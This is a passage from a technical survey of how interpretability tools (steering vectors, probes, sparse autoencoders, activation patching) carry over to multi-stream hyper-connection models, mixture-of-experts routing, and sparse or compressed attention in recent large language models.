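The most heavily read streams change with depth. Streams 0 and 1 have the largest read weight at 32 of the 44 blocks in the first 22 layers, while streams 2 and 3 have it at 36 of the 42 blocks after that. At 38% of blocks, the model reads mainly from one stream and writes mainly to another. A steering vector added to stream 0 might work well in early layers and weakly in later ones, and a researcher who tested only late layers could wrongly conclude that the model has no such direction.

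The streams also differ in content. After the first layer, the cosine similarity between two streams averages 0.404, where 1 means the same direction and unrelated vectors of this width would be close to 0. So a probe fitted on one stream may not work on another.

To see whether the mixers matter, Zhao and colleagues replaced them with the identity matrix, which carries each stream forward separately. This raised perplexity by 41% in layers 0–21 but by only 1.9% in layers 22–42. When they instead replaced each early mixer with its average over many tokens, perplexity rose by 0.2%. The early mixers are important, but they mix the streams in almost the same way for every token. For steering, a researcher could therefore measure them once and calculate in advance roughly where a vector added to one stream will end up.

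The late mixers still leak a little between streams. Their average distance from the identity implies that a stream keeps about 98% of its contents at each block. If the leak were even, a vector added to one stream at layer 22 would keep about half its strength in that stream after the remaining 42 blocks. The model can predict text almost as well without this mixing, but someone steering through a single stream would have to allow for it.

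### Other models organise their streams differently

*Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) found a different pattern in smaller four-stream models, with about 120 and 360 million parameters. One stream soon provided most of each block's input, received most of its output and grew much larger than the rest. A researcher could nearly ignore the other three streams in such a model and use ordinary single-stream tools. Doing so in DeepSeek-V4-Flash would miss a lot, because no stream dominates throughout.

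Alimaskina and colleagues also trained sparse crosscoders to find out which streams hold recognisable features. A sparse crosscoder is a variant of an SAE that reconstructs every stream from one sparse code $a$, using a separate dictionary for each stream, $\hat x^{(s)} = D^{(s)} a$. They assigned each feature to the stream in which its dictionary vector was longest. From layer 4 on, most features belonged to the dominant stream. This may partly reflect the dominant stream's size, since a larger stream needs longer dictionary vectors unless researchers first rescale the streams. The experiment shows that researchers can train a dictionary across several streams at once, and it is the closest work so far to training an SAE on a multi-stream model.

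The two studies restricted mixing at different stages, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Alimaskina and colleagues trained their small models with five out of every six mixers fixed to the identity, so the models could adapt. This slightly lowered the medium model's perplexity on held-out text from its training collection, from 26.2 to 25.9. Zhao and colleagues removed the early mixers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash after training, which seriously damaged the model. The small models also used a variant called mHC-lite, whose mixers start very close to the identity according to *mHC-lite* (2026), so some of the weak mixing may just be left over from the start of training.

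In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a four-stream mHC model with 781 million parameters and ran causal tests on its streams. They set two streams to zero at a given layer, restored one, and measured recovery, which is the share of the zeroing's effect on the model's next-token distribution that the restored stream undoes. For streams 0 and 2, restoring either one recovered 75–81%, so each can largely stand in for the other. For streams 1 and 3, restoring stream 3 recovered 82% but restoring stream 1 recovered only 67%, although the two have similar representations.

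This redundancy complicates activation patching. If a researcher patches one stream and the output hardly changes, another stream may have supplied the same information. Ruling that out requires patching the streams together as well as separately. The model in this study was also weak. It answered only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly, so Peng and colleagues measured changes in the whole next-token distribution rather than in correct answers. Their results show that activation patching can be run on a multi-stream model, but they don't yet show that it can locate a fact or a behaviour there.

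Two further studies added streams to existing models. Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, wrapped the blocks of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with a single stream, and trained only the new maps. They applied the logit lens to each stream separately and switched streams off one at a time. They found little sign of a dominant stream, and the stream that mattered most varied with the prompt. On completions where the model was confident, the lens showed no specialisation between streams. This was an unusually easy test of the lens, easier than a model trained with four streams from the start would be, because the blocks and the unembedding had learned a common format before the streams were added.

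The other study, *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues, 2026), added streams to a text encoder and trained it for document search. When all streams served the same objectives, they stayed very similar throughout the network. When half served exact word matching and half served matching by meaning, the two groups diverged in the last layers. A stream's role therefore depends on training as well as design.

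In these cases, findings fail to transfer. A researcher who learns that one stream dominates in a small mHC model cannot assume the same of a large one. Artefacts face an additional obstacle because the streams start as identical copies, so nothing determines which stream takes on which role. Relabelling the streams along with their maps leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. To carry a stream-specific probe between two separately trained four-stream models, a researcher must therefore find which of 24 possible orderings matches the streams, as well as the rotation already needed between two dense transformers.

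### Steering DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the tools nobody has tried

One steering tool for DeepSeek-V4-Flash already exists. DwarfStar 4, or DS4, is a program by the developer antirez for running the model on a user's own machine. Its documentation, DS4's *Directional Steering*, describes an edit to the output $y$ of an attention or feed-forward block, using one direction $u$ of length 1 and width 4,096 per layer:

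$$y \leftarrow y - s\,u\,(u \cdot y).$$

A scale of $s = 1$ removes the direction, $s = -1$ doubles its strength, and $s = 2$ reverses it. The edit happens before the write map distributes the output, so the user doesn't have to choose a stream. The example direction is a difference of means over 100 pairs of prompts, where each pair asks for the same information once tersely and once in detail. Amplifying the terse direction shortened the model's answer about why databases use indexes from 136 words to 67, and reversing it lengthened the answer about what DNS does from 44 words to 171.

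This is method transfer to a large mHC model, but the evidence is only a few informal checks. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash means LLM steering is interesting again*, Goedecke calls the feature rudimentary and notes that asking for a shorter answer could have the same effect. A better test would steer a behaviour that prompting cannot easily change, such as refusal, and use random directions for comparison. To check the derivation above, it could also compare editing block outputs with adding the same vector to all four streams.

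Some steering methods do not depend on the design of the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one that places trained vectors at the start of the input, before the first block. However, this method cannot target a representation that appears only in a middle layer.

There appears to be no published SAE, Jacobian lens, or truthfulness or deception probe for DeepSeek-V4. The computation required is probably not the main obstacle. A Jacobian lens from all four streams to a single final vector would be no larger per layer than the existing one for Llama 70B. An SAE on the joined streams would take 16,384 numbers as input, four times as many as an SAE on one stream. Researchers could start with ordinary SAEs on block inputs or outputs, which still have 4,096 numbers, though each SAE would cover only what one block reads or writes. Most tools with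 published tests on multi-stream models need little or no fitting, and most of those tests used models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

Designers have not settled on mHC either. Zhao and colleagues point to Tencent's Hy4-preview, which keeps four streams but fixes the mixers to the identity, and to Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which passes four branches through gates that depend on the input. With identity mixers, a vector added to one stream stays in that stream. Gates could make steering harder, because a gate that shrinks a branch also shrinks any steering vector in it, and the guarantee from the row sums no longer applies. In small-scale tests from *cmHC* (2026), four streams with no mixing reached a lower training loss than the earlier hyper-connection methods, so later models may well drop the mixers.

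A design in which each block uses attention to choose among the outputs of all earlier blocks would depart further from the standard residual stream. It would have no running vector, so a researcher could not add a steering vector once and expect it to persist. Probes and SAEs could still attach to each block's output, because its width would be fixed, but a steering vector added to one output would reach each later block only to the extent that the block selected that output.

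## Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model keeps the single residual stream of a dense transformer but replaces the feed-forward block in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts. Each token passes through only a few experts, so the model can have many more parameters than it uses for any one token. Most large open-weight language models now use this design. Probes, SAEs and steering vectors work on the residual stream, and researchers have refitted them to MoE models with few changes. Interventions are harder to interpret than in dense models, because changing an activation can also change which experts process it.

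### How the layer chooses its experts

Each layer has a router, a small matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert. The router multiplies the layer's input $h$ by this matrix to get a score for every expert, and the model runs only the set $S$ of the $k$ highest scorers:

$$r = W_r h, \qquad g_j = \frac{e^{r_j}}{\sum_{i \in S} e^{r_i}}, \qquad y = \sum_{j \in S} g_j E_j(h) + \sum_{s} E^{\text{shared}}_s(h).$$

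Here $E_j(h)$ is the output of expert $j$ and $g_j$ is its weight. The last sum covers shared experts, which some models run for every token regardless of the router's scores. *Routes of Reasoning* (Wang, Fayyaz and Peng, 2026) uses this formula, but the details vary between models. For example, the weights of the selected experts do not add up to one in some models.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, which appears in many of the studies below, has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and runs eight of them per token, so it uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Mixtral 8x7B runs two of eight experts, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs four of 32. In all three models, the output $y$ is as wide as the residual stream, and the layer adds it to the stream as usual.

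### When steering switches experts

Suppose a researcher adds a steering vector $\alpha v$ just before such a layer. Ignoring the usual rescaling, the scores become $r + \alpha W_r v$. If $w_i$ is the router's row for expert $i$, then an unselected expert $j$ overtakes a selected expert $i$ once

$$\alpha > \frac{r_i - r_j}{(w_j - w_i)\cdot v},$$

provided the denominator is positive. Below the lowest such threshold, the layer's output changes smoothly with $\alpha$. At the threshold one expert's contribution vanishes and another's appears.

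Suppose a layer has three experts and runs the two with the highest router scores. For some token, the scores are 2.00, 1.00 and 0.95. For simplicity, each expert's output is reduced to the amount it would add to the score of a single vocabulary word: 1 for expert 1, 4 for expert 2 and −4 for expert 3. The steering vector raises expert 3's router score by $\alpha$ and leaves the other two unchanged. The last column shows a dense version of the layer, in which all three experts always run.

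| $\alpha$ | Expert 3's score | Experts that run | Output with the best two | Output with all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 1 and 2 | 1.81 | 0.62 |
| 0.04 | 0.99 | 1 and 2 | 1.81 | 0.59 |
| 0.06 | 1.01 | 1 and 3 | −0.35 | 0.57 |
| 0.10 | 1.05 | 1 and 3 | −0.39 | 0.53 |

Between $\alpha = 0.04$ and $\alpha = 0.06$, the dense output falls by 0.02 and the MoE output by 2.16. Tools that rely on derivatives can't detect the MoE drop in advance, because the derivative of the MoE output at $\alpha = 0$ is exactly zero. A tiny change in an unselected expert's score has no effect. A Jacobian lens on an MoE model has the same limitation, since its derivatives cover only the experts that ran and leave out any that were nearly selected.

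The example exaggerates the size of a typical jump. The expert that drops out is always the selected one with the lowest score, so if the weights add up to one, its share is at most $1/k$, or an eighth in Qwen3-30B-A3B. But a steering vector stays in the residual stream and passes dozens of routers, so it can cause jumps at many layers. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that an input drifting at random will almost surely reach a switching point eventually, and that the first one it reaches will almost surely involve just two tied experts. They also propose blending in experts whose scores are close to the cutoff, a fix that works on existing models.

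To measure how much of a steering effect comes from switching experts, a researcher can record which experts the model selects without steering and then force the steered run to use the same ones. Any effect that remains does not depend on switching.

### Patching when the two runs use different experts

Activation patching assumes that the same component is active in both runs, but an expert in an MoE layer may be active in one run and idle in the other. Different inputs usually select different experts. When *RouteVerify* (2026) replaced one example's router scores with another's, the selection changed in 49 to 63 of 64 cases, depending on the model. A patch in an early layer can also reroute the token in later layers. The measured effect then reflects both the information in the patched activation and the use of different weights.

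*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) handled this by holding the routing fixed. The researchers gave a model prompts such as "Virginia State Route 33 is located in" and measured how strongly it preferred the right answer (Virginia) to a wrong one (Milan). Adding noise to the subject's tokens reduced that preference. They then restored the original output of one MoE block at the last position and measured how much of the preference came back.

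To divide that recovery among the experts, they defined an expert's contribution $c_e$ as the change in the block's output when they suppress that expert without letting the router choose a replacement. An expert that the router did not select contributes zero. They then added the difference between the two runs,

$$\delta_e = c_e(\text{clean}) - c_e(\text{noised}),$$

to the noised run. The results cover 128 facts per model that played no part in choosing the layer or expert.

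In Qwen3-30B-A3B, restoring the block at layer 44 raised the score gap between the two answers by 0.90. Expert 69 alone accounted for 0.46 of that, against an average of about 0.06 for the other active experts. In Mixtral, the chosen block, at layer 19, recovered 0.46, but the chosen expert there recovered only 0.10 and did worse than the other active experts. Together, the two experts the router had selected beat random pairs by 0.30. So the method transferred to both models, but the finding that one expert contributes a lot on its own did not.

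With fixed routing, the experiment also measures only what an expert contributed along the route the token took, which may differ from what the model would do without that expert. In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026) removed single experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B and found no reliable drop in the concepts those experts usually handled, possibly because other experts compensated.

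### Are experts easier to understand than dense layers?

An expert processes only some of the tokens, so it might have fewer concepts to store and need less superposition. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) found less superposition in toy models with experts. When they split a network into 4, 10 or 20 experts without changing the total number of parameters, the network stored fewer features per dimension, although the dense version reconstructed its inputs somewhat better.

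Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same pattern in 12 language models, using 58 concepts from grammar, code, the typesetting language LaTeX and ordinary text. Their method, $k$-sparse probing, measures how many neurons a probe needs in order to recognise a concept. (This $k$ has nothing to do with the number of experts.) For each neuron $j$ they computed the difference in its average activation with and without the concept,

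$$a_j = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{concept}] - \mathbb{E}[h_j \mid \text{no concept}]\,\big|,$$

kept the $k$ neurons with the largest differences, and fitted a probe on those alone. If one neuron does nearly as well as 64, the model has a neuron that tracks the concept.

One neuron was often enough in the MoE models but much less often in the dense ones. OLMoE-1B-7B uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters per token. It clearly outperformed OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses all 7 billion, so a larger parameter count does not explain the result. The advantage also grew with sparsity. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts per token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs a sixteenth.

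However, the comparison favours the MoE models. To find an upper bound for both architectures, Herbst and colleagues trained a probe on every layer of each dense model and on every expert in every layer of each MoE model, then reported the best one for each concept. They therefore chose the best from 1,024 probes for OLMoE and 6,144 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, but from only one probe per layer for a dense model.

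They also tested each expert only on the tokens that its router sent to it. With 5,000 tokens per concept, an average Qwen3 expert receives about 310, and a quarter of those, fewer than 80, serve as its test set. The best of thousands of scores on such small samples will tend to be too high even if all the experts are equally good. The router also makes each expert's task easier by removing many of the tokens that its neurons would otherwise have to tell apart.

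Both problems get worse as routing gets sparser, because there are more experts to choose from and fewer tokens for each. We would therefore expect this trend with sparsity from selection alone, though selection may not explain all of it. A fairer test would choose the expert using one set of tokens and score it on another. It would also choose from an equal number of neuron groups in the dense model.

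Herbst and colleagues then labelled whole experts. For each expert, they collected the passages in which it added most to the residual stream and asked a language model to describe what the passages had in common. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, and one Qwen3 expert completes lists of Iranian provinces and counties. A second language model used the labels to judge which passages belonged to which expert. Most labels had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) above 0.8. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in narrow tasks.

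### An expert for C code and spices

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used SAEs to find the 20 features that best predict when the router selects a given expert, and sorted the features' descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert's features would all fall into one cluster if it covered a single coherent domain, and into about $50\,(1 - 0.98^{20}) \approx 16.6$ clusters if they were distributed at random. On average, an expert's features occupied 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. One expert responded both to C/C++ preprocessor directives and to spices and herbs.

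Lasy and colleagues call this superposed specialisation and suggest two causes. Topics that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference. Training also pushes the router to spread each batch of text evenly over the experts, so if a batch covers only a few topics, the router has to split each topic among many experts.

Requiring an expert's features to fall in one cluster is a strict test of coherence. With 50 clusters, features for anatomy, diseases and surgery could easily land in three different ones, and most people would still call their expert medical. The averages are also well below chance, so experts do have some thematic focus, but no reasonable domain includes both C code and spices.

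Lasy and colleagues also compared ways of describing an expert in words. For the first two methods in the table, a language model read each description and judged whether the expert had processed marked tokens in a passage. No model judged the token list, which counted as a "yes" whenever it contained one of the marked tokens. The scores are F1 averages over several layers.

| Basis of the description | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
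|---|---|---|
| SAE features that predict routing (RouterInterp) | 0.492 | 0.602 |
| Passages where the expert adds most to the stream (Herbst and colleagues' method) | 0.383 | 0.305 |
| List of the expert's most frequent tokens | 0.299 | 0.342 |
| None, answering "yes" every time | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The method that scored more than 0.8 in its original test scores 0.305 here on OLMoE, partly because the tests differ. Half the passages in the original test were positive, so answering "yes" every time would have scored 0.67. Its positive passages were also the ones in which the expert was most active, whereas Lasy and colleagues used any passage with a token the router had sent to the expert.

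The two accounts conflict less than their conclusions suggest. An expert with one clean neuron for preprocessor directives and another for spices would do well in $k$-sparse probing and still have no single topic. Lasy and colleagues make a similar point: experts may represent their features cleanly even if the routing decisions mix topics. The accounts do disagree over whether a short label can describe a whole expert. RouterInterp has the better evidence on this question, because an auditor can't use a label that fits an expert only when it is most active to predict what else would break if someone switched the expert off.

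Making experts smaller does not obviously solve the problem. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, built small models with 1,024 single-neuron experts per layer. By their own inspection, about 15% of the experts were clear specialists and 65% were moderately mixed.

More interpretable neurons inside the experts do not guarantee a more interpretable residual stream. In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) trained small dense and MoE models with similar computation per token. They tested how well a description of each coordinate of the feed-forward output fitted that coordinate and no other. The dense model scored higher, at 0.375 compared with 0.268 for the standard MoE model. All selected experts write to the same coordinates, so their contributions overlap. They tested only one trained model of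 each kind, but the result is a reason not to assume that tools applied to the residual stream will benefit from more interpretable neurons inside the experts.

A sequence of experts may be a better unit of analysis than a single expert. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, followed about 10 million tokens through the middle layers of gpt-oss-20b and grouped those that passed through the same sequence of experts. One group contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Chinese term for blood lipids and the Spanish word for fat. If each layer sorts tokens by a different rough criterion, a sequence can be specific even though each expert in it handles a mix of tokens. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, are more sceptical, arguing that routing follows the geometry of the model's activations, which need not match human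 categories unless training encourages it.

### SAEs and probes

The clearest case of method transfer is *Qwen-Scope*, a collection of SAEs that the Qwen team released in May 2026. It covers five dense models and two MoE models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The Qwen3.5 models also replace many of their attention layers with recurrent layers. The team used the same pipeline for all seven models, training a separate SAE on the residual stream at every layer. The only visible change for the MoE models is an extra set of SAEs with 64 times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, compared with 16 times for the dense models. Lasy and colleagues likewise used ordinary SAEs on OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b. Their explanations were weaker where the SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly.

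An SAE on the residual stream receives the experts' outputs only after the layer has added them together. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) instead gave each of the 128 experts at one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. For each token, they used only the dictionaries of the eight experts the router selected, taking up to four features from each. After 10 million tokens of training, this explained 0.518 of the variance in the experts' outputs. A version with the same number of parameters that grouped features by an expert's rank among the eight, instead of its identity, explained 0.481. When they shuffled which dictionary went with which expert for every sequence, the figure fell to 0.387.

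Part of this advantage comes from geometry. Each expert has 704 neurons, so its outputs lie in a subspace of at most 704 dimensions within the 2,816-dimensional stream, and knowing which expert ran narrows the possible outputs before any training. Bistras and Johnson have not measured how much this contributes, tested whether people can interpret the features, or made a comparison with a standard SAE on the layer's combined output. Training also took at least 10% longer than it did for the 0.481 version.

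In a mixture-of-experts model, researchers can also train probes on the router's scores. Wang and colleagues labelled each step in Qwen3-30B-A3B's written reasoning as one of six behaviours, such as planning, deriving a result or checking earlier work, and trained probes to identify the behaviour from one token's activations. A probe on the 2,048-number residual stream reached an F1 score of 0.658. A probe on one router's 128 scores reached 0.608, and one on the combined scores of nine routers reached 0.659. Always guessing the most common behaviour scores 0.096.

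A linear probe on one router's scores can only use information in the residual stream at that layer, because computing $u \cdot W_r h$ is the same as applying the probe $W_r^\top u$ to the layer's input $h$. The router scores are best seen as a compact summary of the stream that happens to preserve most of the information about reasoning behaviour.

### Steering through the stream and through the router

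Researchers can add a vector to an MoE model's residual stream just as they would in a dense model. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026), for example, applied the same probing and steering procedures to the MoE model gpt-oss-20b as to three dense models. To limit unwanted switching between experts, Athmaram and colleagues point to RARE, a method that removes from the steering vector every component that would change the router's scores.

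The correction restricts the vector only slightly at one layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B's router has 128 rows, so the correction removes at most 128 of the residual stream's 2,048 dimensions. But the vector also reaches the routers in all later layers, and each router's scores depend on up to 128 dimensions. If those dimensions are independent across layers, no direction avoids all of the routers once there are 16 of them. By this count, a vector added early in a 48-layer model will shift at least one later router's scores, whatever the vector's direction.

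The alternative is to steer by choosing the experts. Wang and colleagues did this to make models stop re-checking answers they had already found. They identified the experts that a model selects more often during a given behaviour, then set those experts' scores above or below all the others. They tested Gemma 4, two generations of Qwen3 and gpt-oss on four sets of maths, science and cryptography problems. The models generated a median of 30.4% fewer tokens, and accuracy never fell by more than half a percentage point. Applying the same edits to random experts made the output longer in 14 of 16 cases.

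The method transfers across models but needs a good deal of refitting, since Wang and colleagues chose the behaviour, the experts and the number of experts separately for each model and benchmark. The edits can be large, and one configuration suppresses 200 experts across the layers. If experts do many unrelated jobs, as RouterInterp suggests, suppressing this many could damage abilities that the benchmarks don't test. *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) makes smaller edits to improve performance across languages, forcing at most one or two experts into the selection and letting the router choose the rest.

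Control through the router also seems to depend on the type of behaviour. Athmaram and colleagues forced tokens along the path of experts that a model normally uses for another kind of token. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, they sent a colon in computer code along the path for colons in clock times. The share of digits in the following text rose from 9% to 79%, compared with 2% for a random path. A path built from Chinese words about religion raised the probability of English religious words about sevenfold, but from such a low level that the text hardly changed. Digits make further digits likely, which is probably why a small initial effect was enough for the clock times.

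These results carried over unevenly to other MoE models. Relative to a random path, the religion path multiplied the probability of religious words by 3.2 in Qwen1.5-MoE, 1.3 in OLMoE and 0.2 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The clock-time path at first had no effect in OLMoE. Qwen3 rescales the weights of its selected experts to sum to one, but OLMoE does not, so the same intervention more than doubled the total weight of OLMoE's experts. When Athmaram and colleagues kept that total at its normal level, the share of digits rose from 4% to 28%. Without this correction, the failure would have looked like a difference in how the two models use their experts.

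### The largest open models

Most of the models in these studies have between 7 and 50 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. Herbst and colleagues left it out because they lacked the memory and computing power, but they expect their findings to hold for it because its routing is about as sparse as in the models they tested. Size is especially a problem with MoE models because all the experts have to be in memory, even though only a few run for each token. None of the SAE or steering studies above used models from Kimi or GLM, two other families of very large open MoE models.

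The main exception is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. DS4's steering tool edits the output of each feed-forward block after the layer has combined its experts' outputs, so the user doesn't need to know which experts ran. DS4's informal checks suggest that a direction computed from a few hundred prompts can still steer a model of this size.

Tools that work on the residual stream should scale up more easily than tools that target individual experts. The size of an SAE trained on the stream depends on the stream's width, not the number of experts. Expert-level methods need a label, a dictionary or a causal test for each expert in each layer, and their results already differ between Qwen3 and Mixtral. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a small relative of the large DeepSeek models, forcing the religion path did not work at all. Athmaram and colleagues suspect this is because the model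 has shared experts, which run for every token, so a concept may not depend on any single routed expert.

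## Attention-head analysis under compressed, sparse and million-token attention

Designers have changed attention as much as the feed-forward block, mostly to save computation and memory. With full attention, a model compares every token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the input's length. To handle long inputs, newer models share keys between heads, store them in compressed form or skip most of the earlier text. Researchers can still attach probes and SAEs to the residual stream in the same place. These changes are more likely to affect analysis of individual attention heads, because it uses the keys, values and weights that the new designs alter.

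### What researchers read from a head

The attention pattern is the table of weights $a_{ij}$ that a head gives to earlier tokens. Researchers also study two maps, which they get by multiplying the head's weight matrices together:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{h_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, h_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, h_j.$$

The query-key map $W_Q^\top W_K$ determines where a head looks, and the output-value map $W_O W_V$ determines what it copies from there. Both have a rank of at most $d_{\text{head}}$, and a researcher can study them without running the model. (Many models also rotate queries and keys according to position, which makes the query-key map depend on the distance between tokens.)

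The pattern is the easiest of these to display, but it is weak evidence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments in which very different patterns produced identical predictions and removing heavily attended tokens often changed little. Researchers therefore switch heads off to see what they do. When Michel and colleagues tried this in 2019 on the 144 heads of BERT, an early language model, they found that most heads contributed little.

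Induction heads, which complete "A B … A" with "B", are the best-known result of this kind of analysis. Their query-key map finds the token that followed the earlier A, and their output-value map copies it. Barez and colleagues still use induction heads as a case study in their chapters on features, circuits and training.

Retrieval heads, which Wu and colleagues described in 2024, copy information from anywhere in a long text. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) says they make up 3–6% of all heads. However, *Lost in a Few Heads* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) cites later work arguing that different heads do the retrieving at different points in a single generated answer.

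### Shared keys, latent vectors and windows

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share the same keys and values. MiniCPM4-8B, a small open model, has 32 query heads per layer but only two key-value heads. Each query head still has its own $W_Q$ and its own part of $W_O$, so it has its own attention pattern and two maps. But patching one key or value affects all 16 heads that share it. To test a single head, a researcher has to patch its query or its output.

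Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek used up to V3.2, stores one short vector $c_j = W_D h_j$ per token and rebuilds every head's keys and values from it. If $W_{UK}$ and $W_{UV}$ are the matrices that rebuild them for one head, its maps become

$$W_Q^\top W_{UK} W_D \quad\text{and}\quad W_O W_{UV} W_D.$$

Apart from a rescaling of $c_j$, these are low-rank matrices of the same kind as before. The query and key store position in separate coordinates, and the model adds the product of these coordinates to the score. The content part of the query-key map therefore stays the same at every distance, which could make it easier to analyse than in a standard model. But editing $c_j$ affects every head in the layer.

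A sliding window does not change either map, but it sets every attention weight beyond the last few hundred or thousand tokens to zero. A head that copies from the previous token works as usual, but an induction head cannot use an earlier occurrence outside its window. Distant text can still have an influence, because information can move up to one window further with each layer, or through recurrent layers in models that have them. A single layer's attention pattern does not show this indirect influence.

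### When a separate module chooses the tokens

DeepSeek-V3.2 added a small module to each layer, the indexer, which scores every earlier token and lets the heads attend only to the best 2,048. *AttentionIndex* (2026) gives the score of token $s$ for the current token $t$ as

$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}(q^I_{t,j} \cdot k^I_s),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and $j$ runs over the indexer's own heads. The queries $q^I$ and keys $k^I$ come from different matrices than those of the main attention. Even so, each product $q^I \cdot k^I$ is a low-rank function of two token vectors, just like an ordinary attention score, as *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) points out. Researchers can therefore compute a query-key map for each indexer head. No single matrix describes the whole indexer, because the ReLU and the weights $w_{t,j}$ come in between. It has no output-value map,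 since it copies nothing.

According to *IndexCache* (2026), DeepSeek first trains only the indexer, to imitate the layer's full attention combined over all heads, and then trains the whole model with selection on. Because the target combines all heads, the indexer may score a token too low if it matters to only one head.

Selection also makes attention patterns harder to read. A token's weight can be zero because the head scored it very low or because the indexer left it out. Dropping a token also raises the weights of the others. If a head gives three tokens weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the indexer drops the first, the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4, although their scores have not changed.

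In *Understanding Sparse Attention Selectivity in Long-Context Foundation Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026) reject attention weights as a diagnostic, partly for this reason, and intervene on the selection instead. They ran four dense models with a method that skips blocks of text, and forced the selection to include either a block with misleading evidence or one with correct evidence. In 13 of 16 combinations of model, task and compression level, the misleading block favoured the wrong answer significantly more than the correct block did, by up to 2.08 logits (the units of the model's raw scores). Replaying the model's own selection changed no answers, so the forcing did no damage by itself.

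Activation patching needs the same control. A patch can change which tokens the indexer selects, just as it can change which experts run in an MoE model, so researchers should also repeat the test with the original selection held fixed. The problem can arise even in a dense model, because the serving software may add its own token selection. *SparseEngine* (Hao, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such program with 15 methods for selecting, discarding or compressing keys and values.

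Few studies appear to directly examine the heads and indexers in DeepSeek's own models. Much of the evidence consists of plots in engineering papers. *HISA* (2026) shows DeepSeek-V3.2's attention on one code sample, where heavily weighted tokens form continuous spans, such as blocks of code, that persist across layers. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) shows the indexer in another model, LongCat, selecting the task description and the one line that contains the answer. The selector in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) always picks recent tokens and the start of the text, but it picks different distant passages for different groups of heads. These plots suggest that selectors learn sensible patterns, but they involve no interventions.

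### Heads that lose the text they need

Zhang and Chen provide much stronger evidence, mostly on models that select whole blocks of text. In their main task, the model must find one entry, the "needle", in a long list of similar entries. With block selection, MiniCPM4.1-8B got 54.1% right at 64,000 tokens, and 97.1% with full attention. Choosing the same number of blocks by their true attention weight raised accuracy to 97.5%, so the selector was picking enough blocks but the wrong ones.

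To find the heads responsible, they blended each head's output under selection with its output under full attention,

$$o(\alpha) = o_{\text{sparse}} + \alpha\,(o_{\text{full}} - o_{\text{sparse}}),$$

raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in all heads together, and added up how much each head's blend changed the log-probability of the correct answer along the way. Three of the 64 key-value heads stood out. Full attention in those three restored accuracy to 97.5%, while full attention in the other 61 reached only 61.8%. Zhang and Chen call them blind heads, because they attend to the needle whenever they can but their selector drops its block.

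The selector scores text by the average key in windows of 32 tokens, which dilutes a single important token (the needle). Suppose the needle's attention score is $\Delta$ higher than its neighbours', and every token in a competing block of $L$ tokens scores $\delta$ higher than those neighbours. The needle's block should be selected whenever $\Delta > \delta + \ln L$, but the selector picks the competing block whenever $\Delta < 32\,\delta$. With blocks of 64 tokens and $\delta = 1$, it picks the wrong block for every $\Delta$ between about 5.2 and 32.

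The usual retrieval score, measured in a dense model, ranked the three blind heads below other heads that also retrieve but whose selector already finds the needle. A list of retrieval heads from a dense model is therefore a poor guide to where its sparse version fails.

The same procedure worked on other selectors, with varied results. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The MoBA row uses an easier, single-needle task and counts query heads, while the other rows count key-value heads.

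| Model and selector | Heads the procedure picked | Selection everywhere | Full attention in picked heads | Full attention in as many random heads | Full attention everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, SeerAttention-R | 18 of 288 | 29.8 | 97.7 | 31.4 | 98.7 |
| NSA-8B, NSA | 4 of 64 | 14.1 | 95.2 | 13.5 | 98.1 |
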